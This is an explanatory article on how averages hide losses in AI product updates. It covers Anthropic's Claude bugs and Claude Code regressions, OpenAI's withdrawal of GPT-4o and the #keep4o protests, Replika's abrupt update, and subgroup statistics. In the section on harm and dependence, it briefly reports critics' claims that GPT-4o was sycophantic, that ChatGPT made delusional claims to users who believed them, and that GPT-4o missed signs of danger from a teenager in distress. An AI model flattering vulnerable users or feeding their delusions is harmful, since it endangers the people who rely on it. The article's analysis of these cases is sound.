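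Dilution is a reasonable explanation for the first three weeks, when the only fault affected less than 1% of one model's requests, but a weaker one for the end of August, when 16% of requests were affected. By then, a loss anywhere near 30 points would have shown up in a modest test, provided the test went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its real production systems, which implies that its earlier evaluations did not fully do this. A unit test, which checks one small piece of code, might have been enough to catch the compiler bug, because it could have checked that the most likely token survived selection, regardless of how often customers met the bug. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests.

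### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The faults of 2026 were in the layers above the model. Anthropic traced them to three changes, which affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork:

| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
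| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after an hour or more |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All |

Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of the first change. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Medium effort scored slightly lower in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a dialog box. When users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, the company made the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the higher default.

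A small average loss can mean a large loss for some users. If the average falls by one point and only a tenth of tasks are hard enough to need the extra reasoning, the dilution formula gives a loss of ten points on those tasks. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown, so the loss on hard tasks is unknown. But the people who complained most were doing long engineering jobs, where extra reasoning is most likely to matter.

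The second change was meant to save time and tokens. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so Claude has a record on later turns of why it made each edit. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cache had expired and the system had to process the whole conversation again. Engineers therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

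A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step. It kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

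This bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. It appeared only after a session had paused for an hour, so tests that started a new session and finished within minutes could not trigger it. Staff might have run into it, but an unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal version made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

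Anthropic calls resumed sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison wrote in response to its report that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. Sticky routing had concentrated the 2025 fault on certain people by accident, while this fault affected people who habitually resume sessions. Even if resumed sessions made up only a few percent of all sessions, this fault would have affected most of Willison's work.

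The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

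Anthropic doesn't say how large that evaluation was, or whether 3% means percentage points. If it means a fall from 70% to 67%, detecting it would take about 3,800 answers per version if the two versions answered different questions, and fewer if they answered the same ones. A test of a few hundred questions could easily miss it. With many evaluations, one may also show a drop by chance, though that is less likely when two models show the same drop on the same evaluation.

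Outside measurements disagreed about the size of the decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% with the older Opus 4.1. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Veracode's figures compare two models, so they provide little evidence about the effects of three changes to the software around them. Kennedy's figure covers only one team's work, which may have been unusually exposed to those changes. Neither is a good estimate of the decline for Claude Code users in general.

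### Right symptoms, wrong causes

In both years many users correctly noticed that Claude had become less reliable, but many of them guessed the wrong reason. In 2025 users often accused Anthropic of giving worse answers to save money. Anthropic replied in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand, and its later report attributes all the problems to bugs. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's intentions, but stray Thai characters and a missing top-ranked token look much more like bugs than like a plan to save computing power. Users who thought quality varied by the hour may have been right, because the share of misrouted requests also varied by the hour.

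In 2026 users again blamed the model, although its weights had not changed. The suspicion about computing power was closer to the truth this time, because lower effort and shorter reasoning histories use less of it. A commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspects that "latency" was an excuse for cutting costs on idle sessions. The available evidence doesn't show whether the aim was to reduce latency or costs, because the same change would do both.

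Vendors' first explanations can be wrong in the same way as users' guesses. In his early replies, Boris Cherny pointed to the lower default effort, which was only one of three causes. Nolan reported on 14 April that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had complained of two weeks of sloppy work with effort set to the maximum. The lower default can't explain his complaint, but the deleted reasoning might if he often resumed old sessions. In the same period, a user analysed session logs and described changes in behaviour that broadly fit the causes Anthropic later found.

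Anthropic correctly said that its API, which lets customers' own programs call the model directly, was unaffected throughout the 2026 episode. A company that had built its own product on the API therefore had to look elsewhere for the cause of any decline. Claude Code users did have problems, which came from software that Anthropic had placed between them and the API. Anthropic's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is also true if "models" means the weights. But that distinction would not matter much to someone using Claude Code, because the company did intentionally choose a default that its own tests had shown to be slightly less capable.

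In a status notice on 9 September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true for most of August, but it could mislead readers because it did not reveal that about 30% of Claude Code users had encountered the fault at least once. Anthropic also described the fault as resolved, although it did not finish rolling out the fix to every platform until 18 September.

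Some complaints from 2026 remain unresolved. InfoQ describes a user who found instructions in the system prompt to be "short and concise" after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. This wording differs from the 25-word rule, so Anthropic may have removed that rule and left older instructions in place. The user reported better output with a workaround, which InfoQ treats as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence. Other users noticed that Claude Code handed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. Anthropic's report doesn't discuss this. If it lowers quality, it would again affect only part of the work, and in an automated process people might not notice until several steps later.

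### How long each investigation took

In 2025 Anthropic took 30 days to start fixing the routing fault and published a full account six weeks after the fault began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. It had told customers about some of them sooner. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) refers to an earlier notice about 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4 and 4.1, probably the corrupted output.

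Anthropic drew harsher criticism in 2026, when it published its report on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. Some users told the company they felt "gaslit", because its early replies had implied that nothing was wrong or that they were using the product badly. Kennedy welcomed the report but called a month's wait "crummy", according to Nolan. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre argues that developers need to hear that a vendor is investigating even before it knows the cause.

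LeadDev overstates the problem when it says Anthropic silently degraded Claude Code for seven weeks. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product. The reasoning bug lasted 15 days and the length limit four, and none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April. The criticism of Anthropic's communication is stronger. Anthropic says it began investigating user reports in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. Only the lower default was in effect then, and Anthropic already had test results showing that it reduced quality somewhat. It could have told users this while it looked for other causes.

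The improvements that Anthropic promised in 2025 would not have caught the 2026 faults. The servers and the API were working, so more sensitive server tests would have passed. After the second episode, the company promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. The broader evaluations would probably have caught the length limit, since one of them later did. Wider staff use of the public version is less certain to catch a bug like the deleted reasoning, which engineers missed even when they tested that version.

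Gradual release limits the number of people a fault can harm, but it also makes the fault harder to see in the overall average. If a change lowers scores by 30 points for 1% of users, the average falls by only 0.3 points. The vendor has to compare users who have the change with those who don't, and for a bug like the one in resumed sessions, it also has to look at those sessions separately.

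## Long-term users and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

An average can also dilute the losses of long-term users, the people who used the old version long enough to build habits, workflows or attachments around it. Suppose an update raises satisfaction, on a 100-point scale, by 5 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 10%, all of them long-term users. The average change is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5 points

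A vendor that sees only this figure will probably count the update as a modest success, although a tenth of its users each lost four times as much as anyone else gained. With gains and losses of this size, the average rises if long-term users make up less than a fifth of the total.

### Newcomers, short trials and people who leave

In a growing service, newcomers soon outnumber long-term users. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*, ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so it must have had about 200 million 18 months earlier. Even if all of those people had stayed, they would have made up only 22% of the later total. An A/B test samples whoever is using the product at the time, so its average mostly reflects newcomers, who have no old prompts to rewrite and nothing to relearn.

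Trials can also end before users encounter all the tasks they need to relearn. A long-term user might have 20 recurring tasks, each of which comes up once a month. If an update breaks four of them and each takes an hour to fix, only about one of the four will come up in a one-week trial, so the trial will measure one hour of lost time instead of four. For daily tasks, a short trial overstates the lasting loss because the first days are the hardest.

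Finally, people who leave drop out of later satisfaction figures. Suppose that 70% of a service's 1,000 users are satisfied before the update in the first example, and that satisfaction then rises to 75% among the 900 newer users and falls to 50% among the 100 long-term ones. The overall figure depends on how many of the 50 dissatisfied long-term users cancel:

| Dissatisfied long-term users who leave | Users remaining | Satisfied users | Overall satisfaction |
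|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 725 | 72.5% |
| Half | 975 | 725 | 74.4% |
| All | 950 | 725 | 76.3% |

When dissatisfied long-term users leave, the satisfaction rate among those who remain rises, which makes the update look better. If all 50 leave, the rate reaches 100%. To avoid this, a vendor can list its users on the day before the update and follow everyone on the list, including those who cancel. Some of those who cancel would have left anyway, so the vendor also needs to follow a similar group who kept the old version to estimate how many left because of the update.

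### Removal, return and retirement

To users, replacing one model with another is an update like any other. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time without warning users, who at first could not switch back to it.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint that followed. Some people had lost a workflow, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed a personality they had grown fond of. One Reddit user, whose post got 10,000 upvotes, said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back. He also said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on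 in their work had been a mistake.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the plans, which ranged from the $20 Plus subscription to business and education accounts. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. But in late September, Wu reports, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o.

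On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that newer models offered a better personality and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Later that year, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

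GPT-4o remained available to programmers through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some people used it to build their own replacements. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024, so people could no longer build a replacement with quite the same GPT-4o they had been talking to in 2025.

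### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI did not publish the calculation behind its figure, and some users refused to believe it. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026) quotes one who called it "hilariously pathetic", though she offered no figures of her own. The percentage may well be accurate, but it is a poor measure of what the model's users lost.

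Most ChatGPT users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers had the model selection menu, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, from February 2026, reports more than 900 million weekly users, 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so about 6.6% of users had a paid plan. If OpenAI divided by all users, about 93% of the people in the denominator could not have chosen GPT-4o.

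Among people who could choose GPT-4o, the share using it on a given day would be 0.1/6.6, or about 1.5%, if subscribers were no more likely than anyone else to use ChatGPT that day. They probably were more likely, which lowers the estimate. If they made up 20% of daily users, for example, the share would be 0.5%. Some business customers may not have seen GPT-4o in their menus, which would raise the estimate. OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users* describes workspaces in which older models appear only when legacy access is on. Even at 1.5%, nearly everyone who could choose GPT-4o on a given day used something else.

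The number of people is also uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. OpenAI publishes weekly but not daily user counts, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*. But an average day must have at least a seventh of the weekly total, because everyone in that total used ChatGPT on at least one of the seven days. The latest official figure at the time of the announcement was 800 million weekly users, which implies at least 114 million daily users. If 0.1% of them chose GPT-4o, that is at least 114,000 people. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, the number was about 800,000.

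A daily count also misses occasional users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) takes the figure to mean people who pick GPT-4o on any given day. Someone who talked to it only at weekends would appear in the count on two days out of seven. If everyone used it that often, an average of 114,000 users a day would mean about 400,000 different people over a week.

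Usage also partly reflects which model is the default. When GPT-5 came out, Willison observed that many people had stayed with GPT-4o simply because ChatGPT offered it first. After August 2025, ChatGPT offered the newer models first, so GPT-4o's low use in January 2026 doesn't show that 99.9% of users preferred them. The usage figure also leaves out people who cancelled in August and people who stopped choosing GPT-4o because the system kept switching to another model.

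Usage share measures how many people use a model, but not how much each of them would lose if it were withdrawn. The same 0.1% could be people who tried GPT-4o now and then or people who talked to it every evening. If each of them lost 50 points of satisfaction, the average over all users would fall by 0.05 points, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. Usage share is relevant to whether an old model is worth the cost of running it, which was part of OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI would have had to ask users to learn how much they would lose.

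### What the protesters said

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and three researchers have analysed their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed practical dependence, meaning that the user had built work or routines around GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6.3% expressed both. One user, who had named a persona Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described using GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

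The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few prolific people could have influenced the percentages considerably. People also write for an audience on X and may exaggerate. Lai suggests that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", and 52% of these also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Another 41 posts said explicitly, but in milder words, that OpenAI had taken away a choice, and these were no more likely than the rest to mention rights.

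Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Many posts gave two reasons. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o.

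GPT-4o mini, a language model, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons but not the coding of demands. The check compared the majority labels from five models with one person's labels on 200 posts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the main reasons. That is good enough to show which reasons were common, but not to distinguish 29% from 28%.

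The third study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), compares Japanese and English posts. In a sample of 150 posts from the two days after the removal, over 90% of them from X, it found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. It could also come from differences in who posts on X in each language, or from the many English jokes and memes that fitted no category. Naito and a language model each classified the posts and disagreed on 18% of them. The paper reports the raw agreement of 0.82 as kappa, which would be about 0.70 after correcting for chance.

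| Sample | Posts classified | Period | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, English | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu, 38 languages | 57,419 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |
| Naito, English | 76 | 8–9 August 2025 | 38% |
| Naito, Japanese | 74 | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% |

These shares differ so much partly because the studies use different definitions. Wu's 15% includes only posts that gave trust or a relationship as a reason for keeping the model. The shares can't be used to estimate how many GPT-4o users were attached to it, because every sample consists of people who chose to post, most of them to protest. The studies are more useful for identifying what people felt they had lost. Both Lai and Wu found attachment more often than practical dependence, though people who had only lost a good tool may have been less inclined to join a campaign.

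Wu also argues that average performance can hide uneven effects on users. The posts are consistent with this argument but can't be used to test it, because they include no comparable information from satisfied users.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking into account the conversation up to that point.

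| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

Empathy did not differ significantly. The newer models were better at recognising when someone was in danger and worse at avoiding advice best left to professionals.

Averages over whole conversations hid the most serious result. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection averaged 6.76 over the ten replies, but only 3.6 on the second and third, when the teenager was first describing the problem. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 on every turn. But the newer model scored lower on advice safety when the imaginary user had panic attacks, with 7.64 compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. Each of these figures is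 based on only five conversations per model.

A p-value of 0.115 does not prove that empathy stayed the same. But if we treat the 70 conversations with each model as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.33, so a large fall on this scale is unlikely. In the mental health scenarios, a small but significant difference favoured the newer models.

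It is much less certain whether the scale measures what users missed. Keeman's company, Keido Labs, makes the automated judge, and nobody had yet compared the judge's scores with those of human experts. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for a model that people find exceptionally warm to score higher. The imaginary users also sent the same messages whatever the model replied, so the test could not capture a rapport that had developed over months.

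The study also compared different models from the ones in dispute. OpenAI moved people from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and later to GPT-5.2, but the study tested the smaller GPT-5-mini. It also ran GPT-4o through the API with a short, neutral system prompt, without ChatGPT's own instructions or its memory of the user.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because it was less consistent and they remembered its occasional brilliant replies. Their own data give this little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and less than those of o4-mini, which users did not campaign to keep. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is reasonable but leaves their explanation untested.

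A simpler possibility is that the newer models were just as good at recognising and acknowledging feelings but had a different manner. OpenAI treated the difference as real. In August 2025 Altman said an update to GPT-5 "should feel warmer", according to BGR, and the company later credited users' feedback with improving the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The protesters may therefore have been right that something they valued was missing, even if "empathy" was the wrong word for it.

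### Replika users after an abrupt change

Better evidence of how people react to such a loss comes from Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role play without warning users. Companions that had returned their users' advances now changed the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change.

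Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from a quarter of all posts to 38%. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates is an unlikely explanation. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, which are not the same as diagnoses, rose from 4 to 63. Part of that increase came from the total number of posts tripling, but their share also rose, from 0.13% to 0.65%. At the earlier rate there would have been about 13 such posts, and the removal is the obvious explanation for the other 50 or so.

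De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with users of various companion apps. In one, 320 people imagined that an update had either made their companion cold or changed nothing, and rated how much they would mourn the original on a 100-point scale. The average was 51 for a cold companion and 8 for an unchanged one. Letting people return to the old version lowered the rating for a cold companion only to 39. It raised the rating for an unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

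In another experiment, people imagined an update that improved the companion's understanding of language. They agreed that it was more capable, yet their average mourning rating was 21, compared with 14 for no change. When the improvement let the companion talk to thousands of other users and fall in love with hundreds of them, the average was 40. People can accept that a new version is technically better and still feel that they have lost something, so capability scores can't settle such complaints. All these ratings are for imagined updates, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

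Replika's users differ from typical ChatGPT users. About half have a romantic relationship with their companion, and the company sells the app for that purpose. The findings probably apply to the minority of ChatGPT users who treated GPT-4o as a companion, and much less to people who used it for work.

### Harm, or the end of an unhealthy dependence?

People who consider the withdrawal harmful argue that OpenAI took away support that users had come to rely on. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson, who thinks that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users would grieve as if they had lost a friend. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to Small (2026).

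Others think the attachment itself was the harm. Small reports that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, and that critics considered the model's sycophancy dangerous for vulnerable people. OpenAI had listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Platformer cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens where ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them.

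This evidence is also limited. The claims in a lawsuit are allegations. The dozens of conversations are a small share of the 96,000 collected, which were not a random sample and did not all involve GPT-4o. The self-harm scenario supports the safety argument more directly, because GPT-4o missed signs of danger that GPT-5-mini recognised. But that result depends on the same unvalidated judge as the finding about empathy, so doubts about the judge apply equally to both.

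The two views are partly compatible. People can grieve the loss of a chatbot that was bad for them, just as they can have withdrawal symptoms from a harmful drug, and ending an unhealthy dependence abruptly may still be unsafe. The two sides disagree about whether attached users would have been better off in the long run with GPT-4o or without it. The answer probably varies from person to person, and none of these studies followed the same GPT-4o users from before the model's withdrawal to some months after it.

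The 0.1% figure does not support either side, because if few people used GPT-4o, its withdrawal hurt or protected few people. The argument about dependence does not apply to someone who used GPT-4o to draft advertisements and had to rewrite a year's worth of prompts in two weeks.

A longer overlap between the old and new versions would have helped that person, and Naito recommends a short overlap for everybody. An overlap gives people who are attached to a model time to adjust or find other support. It also prolongs the danger if the model is dangerous for some of them, so a vendor that withdraws a model for safety reasons has grounds to act faster. In its announcement, OpenAI justified the date by citing improvements in newer models and low usage, but neither was an obvious reason to give GPT-4o users 15 days when o3 users later got 90.

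## How subgroup analysis goes wrong

Checking subgroups separately, such as long-term users, coding tasks or requests to older machines, can reveal losses that an average hides. OpenAI found the weaker hardware behind Codex this way. But this kind of analysis also raises false alarms and misses real harm, because there are many subgroups to check and each contains less data than the whole.

### Chance findings

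Suppose a vendor compares two versions of a model in 20 independent groups, and there is no real difference in any of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About half of these chance results look like declines, so each group has about a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" decline, and a critic who searches all 20 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

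A heart-attack trial called ISIS-2 provides the classic demonstration. It randomly gave about 17,000 patients either aspirin or a placebo for a month, and aspirin clearly saved lives. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign and pooled the signs with the least promising results, which were Libra and Gemini. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
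|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, the researchers disliked this kind of analysis and did it before agreeing to a request for more conventional subgroups. Nobody thinks a star sign changes how aspirin works, but many readers would probably have believed the same result for regions or age bands.

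The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the correction also makes real changes harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has only about 41% power at 0.0025.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used for individual questions, is less strict. Suppose the three smallest p-values among the 20 groups are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and all the others are above 0.05. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the thresholds for the three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three are significant. This procedure suits a vendor that is looking for leads to investigate and can tolerate a few false ones.

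Researchers often don't correct for the number of subgroup effects they test. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 cancer trials that reported subgroup results. The trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects in total, and only one trial corrected for the number of tests. Trials that had missed their main goal tested two more subgroup effects on average than those that had met it, which suggests that after a failed trial, researchers look harder for a group in which the treatment worked.

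### Why subgroup tests miss real harm

To show that an update affected long-term users differently from newer ones, a vendor has to measure the effect in each group and compare the two. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives how much data this takes. Let N be the number of users, with half on each version and half in each group, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome. Then

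standard error of the overall effect = 2σ/√N

standard error of the difference between the groups' effects = 4σ/√N

When two groups each contain half the users, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect, because each group's estimate uses half as many users and the difference combines the errors of both estimates. Halving a standard error takes four times as many users, so detecting a difference between groups that is as large as the overall effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. Detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times that sample.

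Detecting an overall fall in approval from 70% to 68% with 80% power takes about 8,400 rated conversations per version. Detecting that approval changed by two points more in one group than in the other takes about 34,000, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 134,000.

Small groups make this harder. If a group makes up a share f of all users, the factor of four becomes 1/(f(1 − f)), which is about 11 when the group is 10% of users and 101 when it is 1%.

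The factor of sixteen is a default for effects that vary moderately, and Gelman notes that larger differences take less data to detect. In the earlier satisfaction example, the gap between newer and long-term users was ten times the average change, so the vendor would need about a ninth as much data to detect the gap as to detect the average change. A severe loss can therefore be easy to find if the vendor thinks to examine the affected group, but the vendor is likely to miss a moderate loss.

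A test with 80% power to detect the overall effect has only 10% power to detect a difference half that size between subgroups. When a test this weak produces a significant result, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference. Subgroup analysis can therefore miss a moderate loss or greatly exaggerate it.

A finding of no significant decline among long-term users is therefore weak evidence that they are unharmed. The US drug regulator made a similar mistake with aspirin. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of the drug for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, too few to show that aspirin did not work for them, but the regulator approved this use for men only and did not include women until 1998.

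A related mistake, which Data Colada describes, is to conclude that two groups differ because the result is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose approval falls by 4 points among programmers and 3 points among writers, each with a standard error of 1.9 points. The fall is significant at the 0.05 level for programmers (p = 0.035) but not for writers (p = 0.11). The difference between the two falls is only one point, with a p-value of 0.71, so there is little evidence that the update affected the groups differently.

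A vendor can adopt a release rule that treats "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for checking an update on a slice, or subgroup of the test data. Under a "no detected harm" rule, the vendor releases the update unless the data show a decline larger than some tolerance. Under a non-inferiority test, the vendor releases it only if the data rule out such a decline. If the tolerance is 5 points, the true decline is 20 points and the standard error is 10 points, the first rule releases the update 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

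Correcting for many comparisons makes the first rule even more permissive, because blocking an update then takes stronger evidence of harm. In a simulation with 512 examples per slice, the rule released a harmful update 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% of the time with 32. The non-inferiority test released it in 2.6% of trials with 32 slices. The harmed slice fell by 2.2 points, just over the tolerance of 2, and the first rule would catch a larger decline more often.

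In the same setup, the safer rule would reject about three quarters of updates that improved all 32 slices by one point. In experiments with a public dataset of digits, Zhang and colleagues' procedure kept the old version every time, because there was too little data to certify the new one.

### Simpson's paradox

A new version can do better in every group and worse overall if the mix of users or tasks changes at the same time. In this invented example, a vendor releases a new version at the end of March and counts successful conversations before and after:

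| Type of conversation | Old version, March | New version, April |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 7,650 of 9,000 (85%) | 5,280 of 6,000 (88%) |
| Coding | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 2,200 of 4,000 (55%) |
| All | 8,150 of 10,000 (81.5%) | 7,480 of 10,000 (74.8%) |

The success rate rises by 3 points for everyday questions and 5 points for coding, but falls by almost 7 points overall. This happens because coding is harder and its share of conversations grew from 10% to 40%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

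To find out whether the new version is better at the same work, the vendor should compare March with April within each row. Applying April's success rates to March's mix gives a single figure of 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 55% = 84.7%, a gain of 3.2 points. But the vendor should use the raw totals to estimate how many failed conversations its support staff may hear about, and failures rose from 1,850 to 2,520. A customer who uses the product only for coding should look at the coding row.

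The opposite case matters more when users complain. If the two columns were swapped, the overall success rate would rise from 74.8% to 81.5% even though the rate for each kind of conversation fell. A vendor could then accurately tell users that the overall rate had improved when all of them were, on average, worse off.

Running both versions on the same test questions prevents the reversal, because the mix of questions is identical. Random assignment in an A/B test also gives both versions a similar mix of users, but the update may change what they ask. If programmers bring harder tasks because the new version can handle them, a lower success rate is partly a sign of improvement. Even if the vendor groups users by what they did before the trial, the tasks within a group may still have become harder.

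### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is a statistical effect, not a fault in a product. Anything chosen for an extreme result will tend to give a less extreme one next time, because luck was probably part of the first result.

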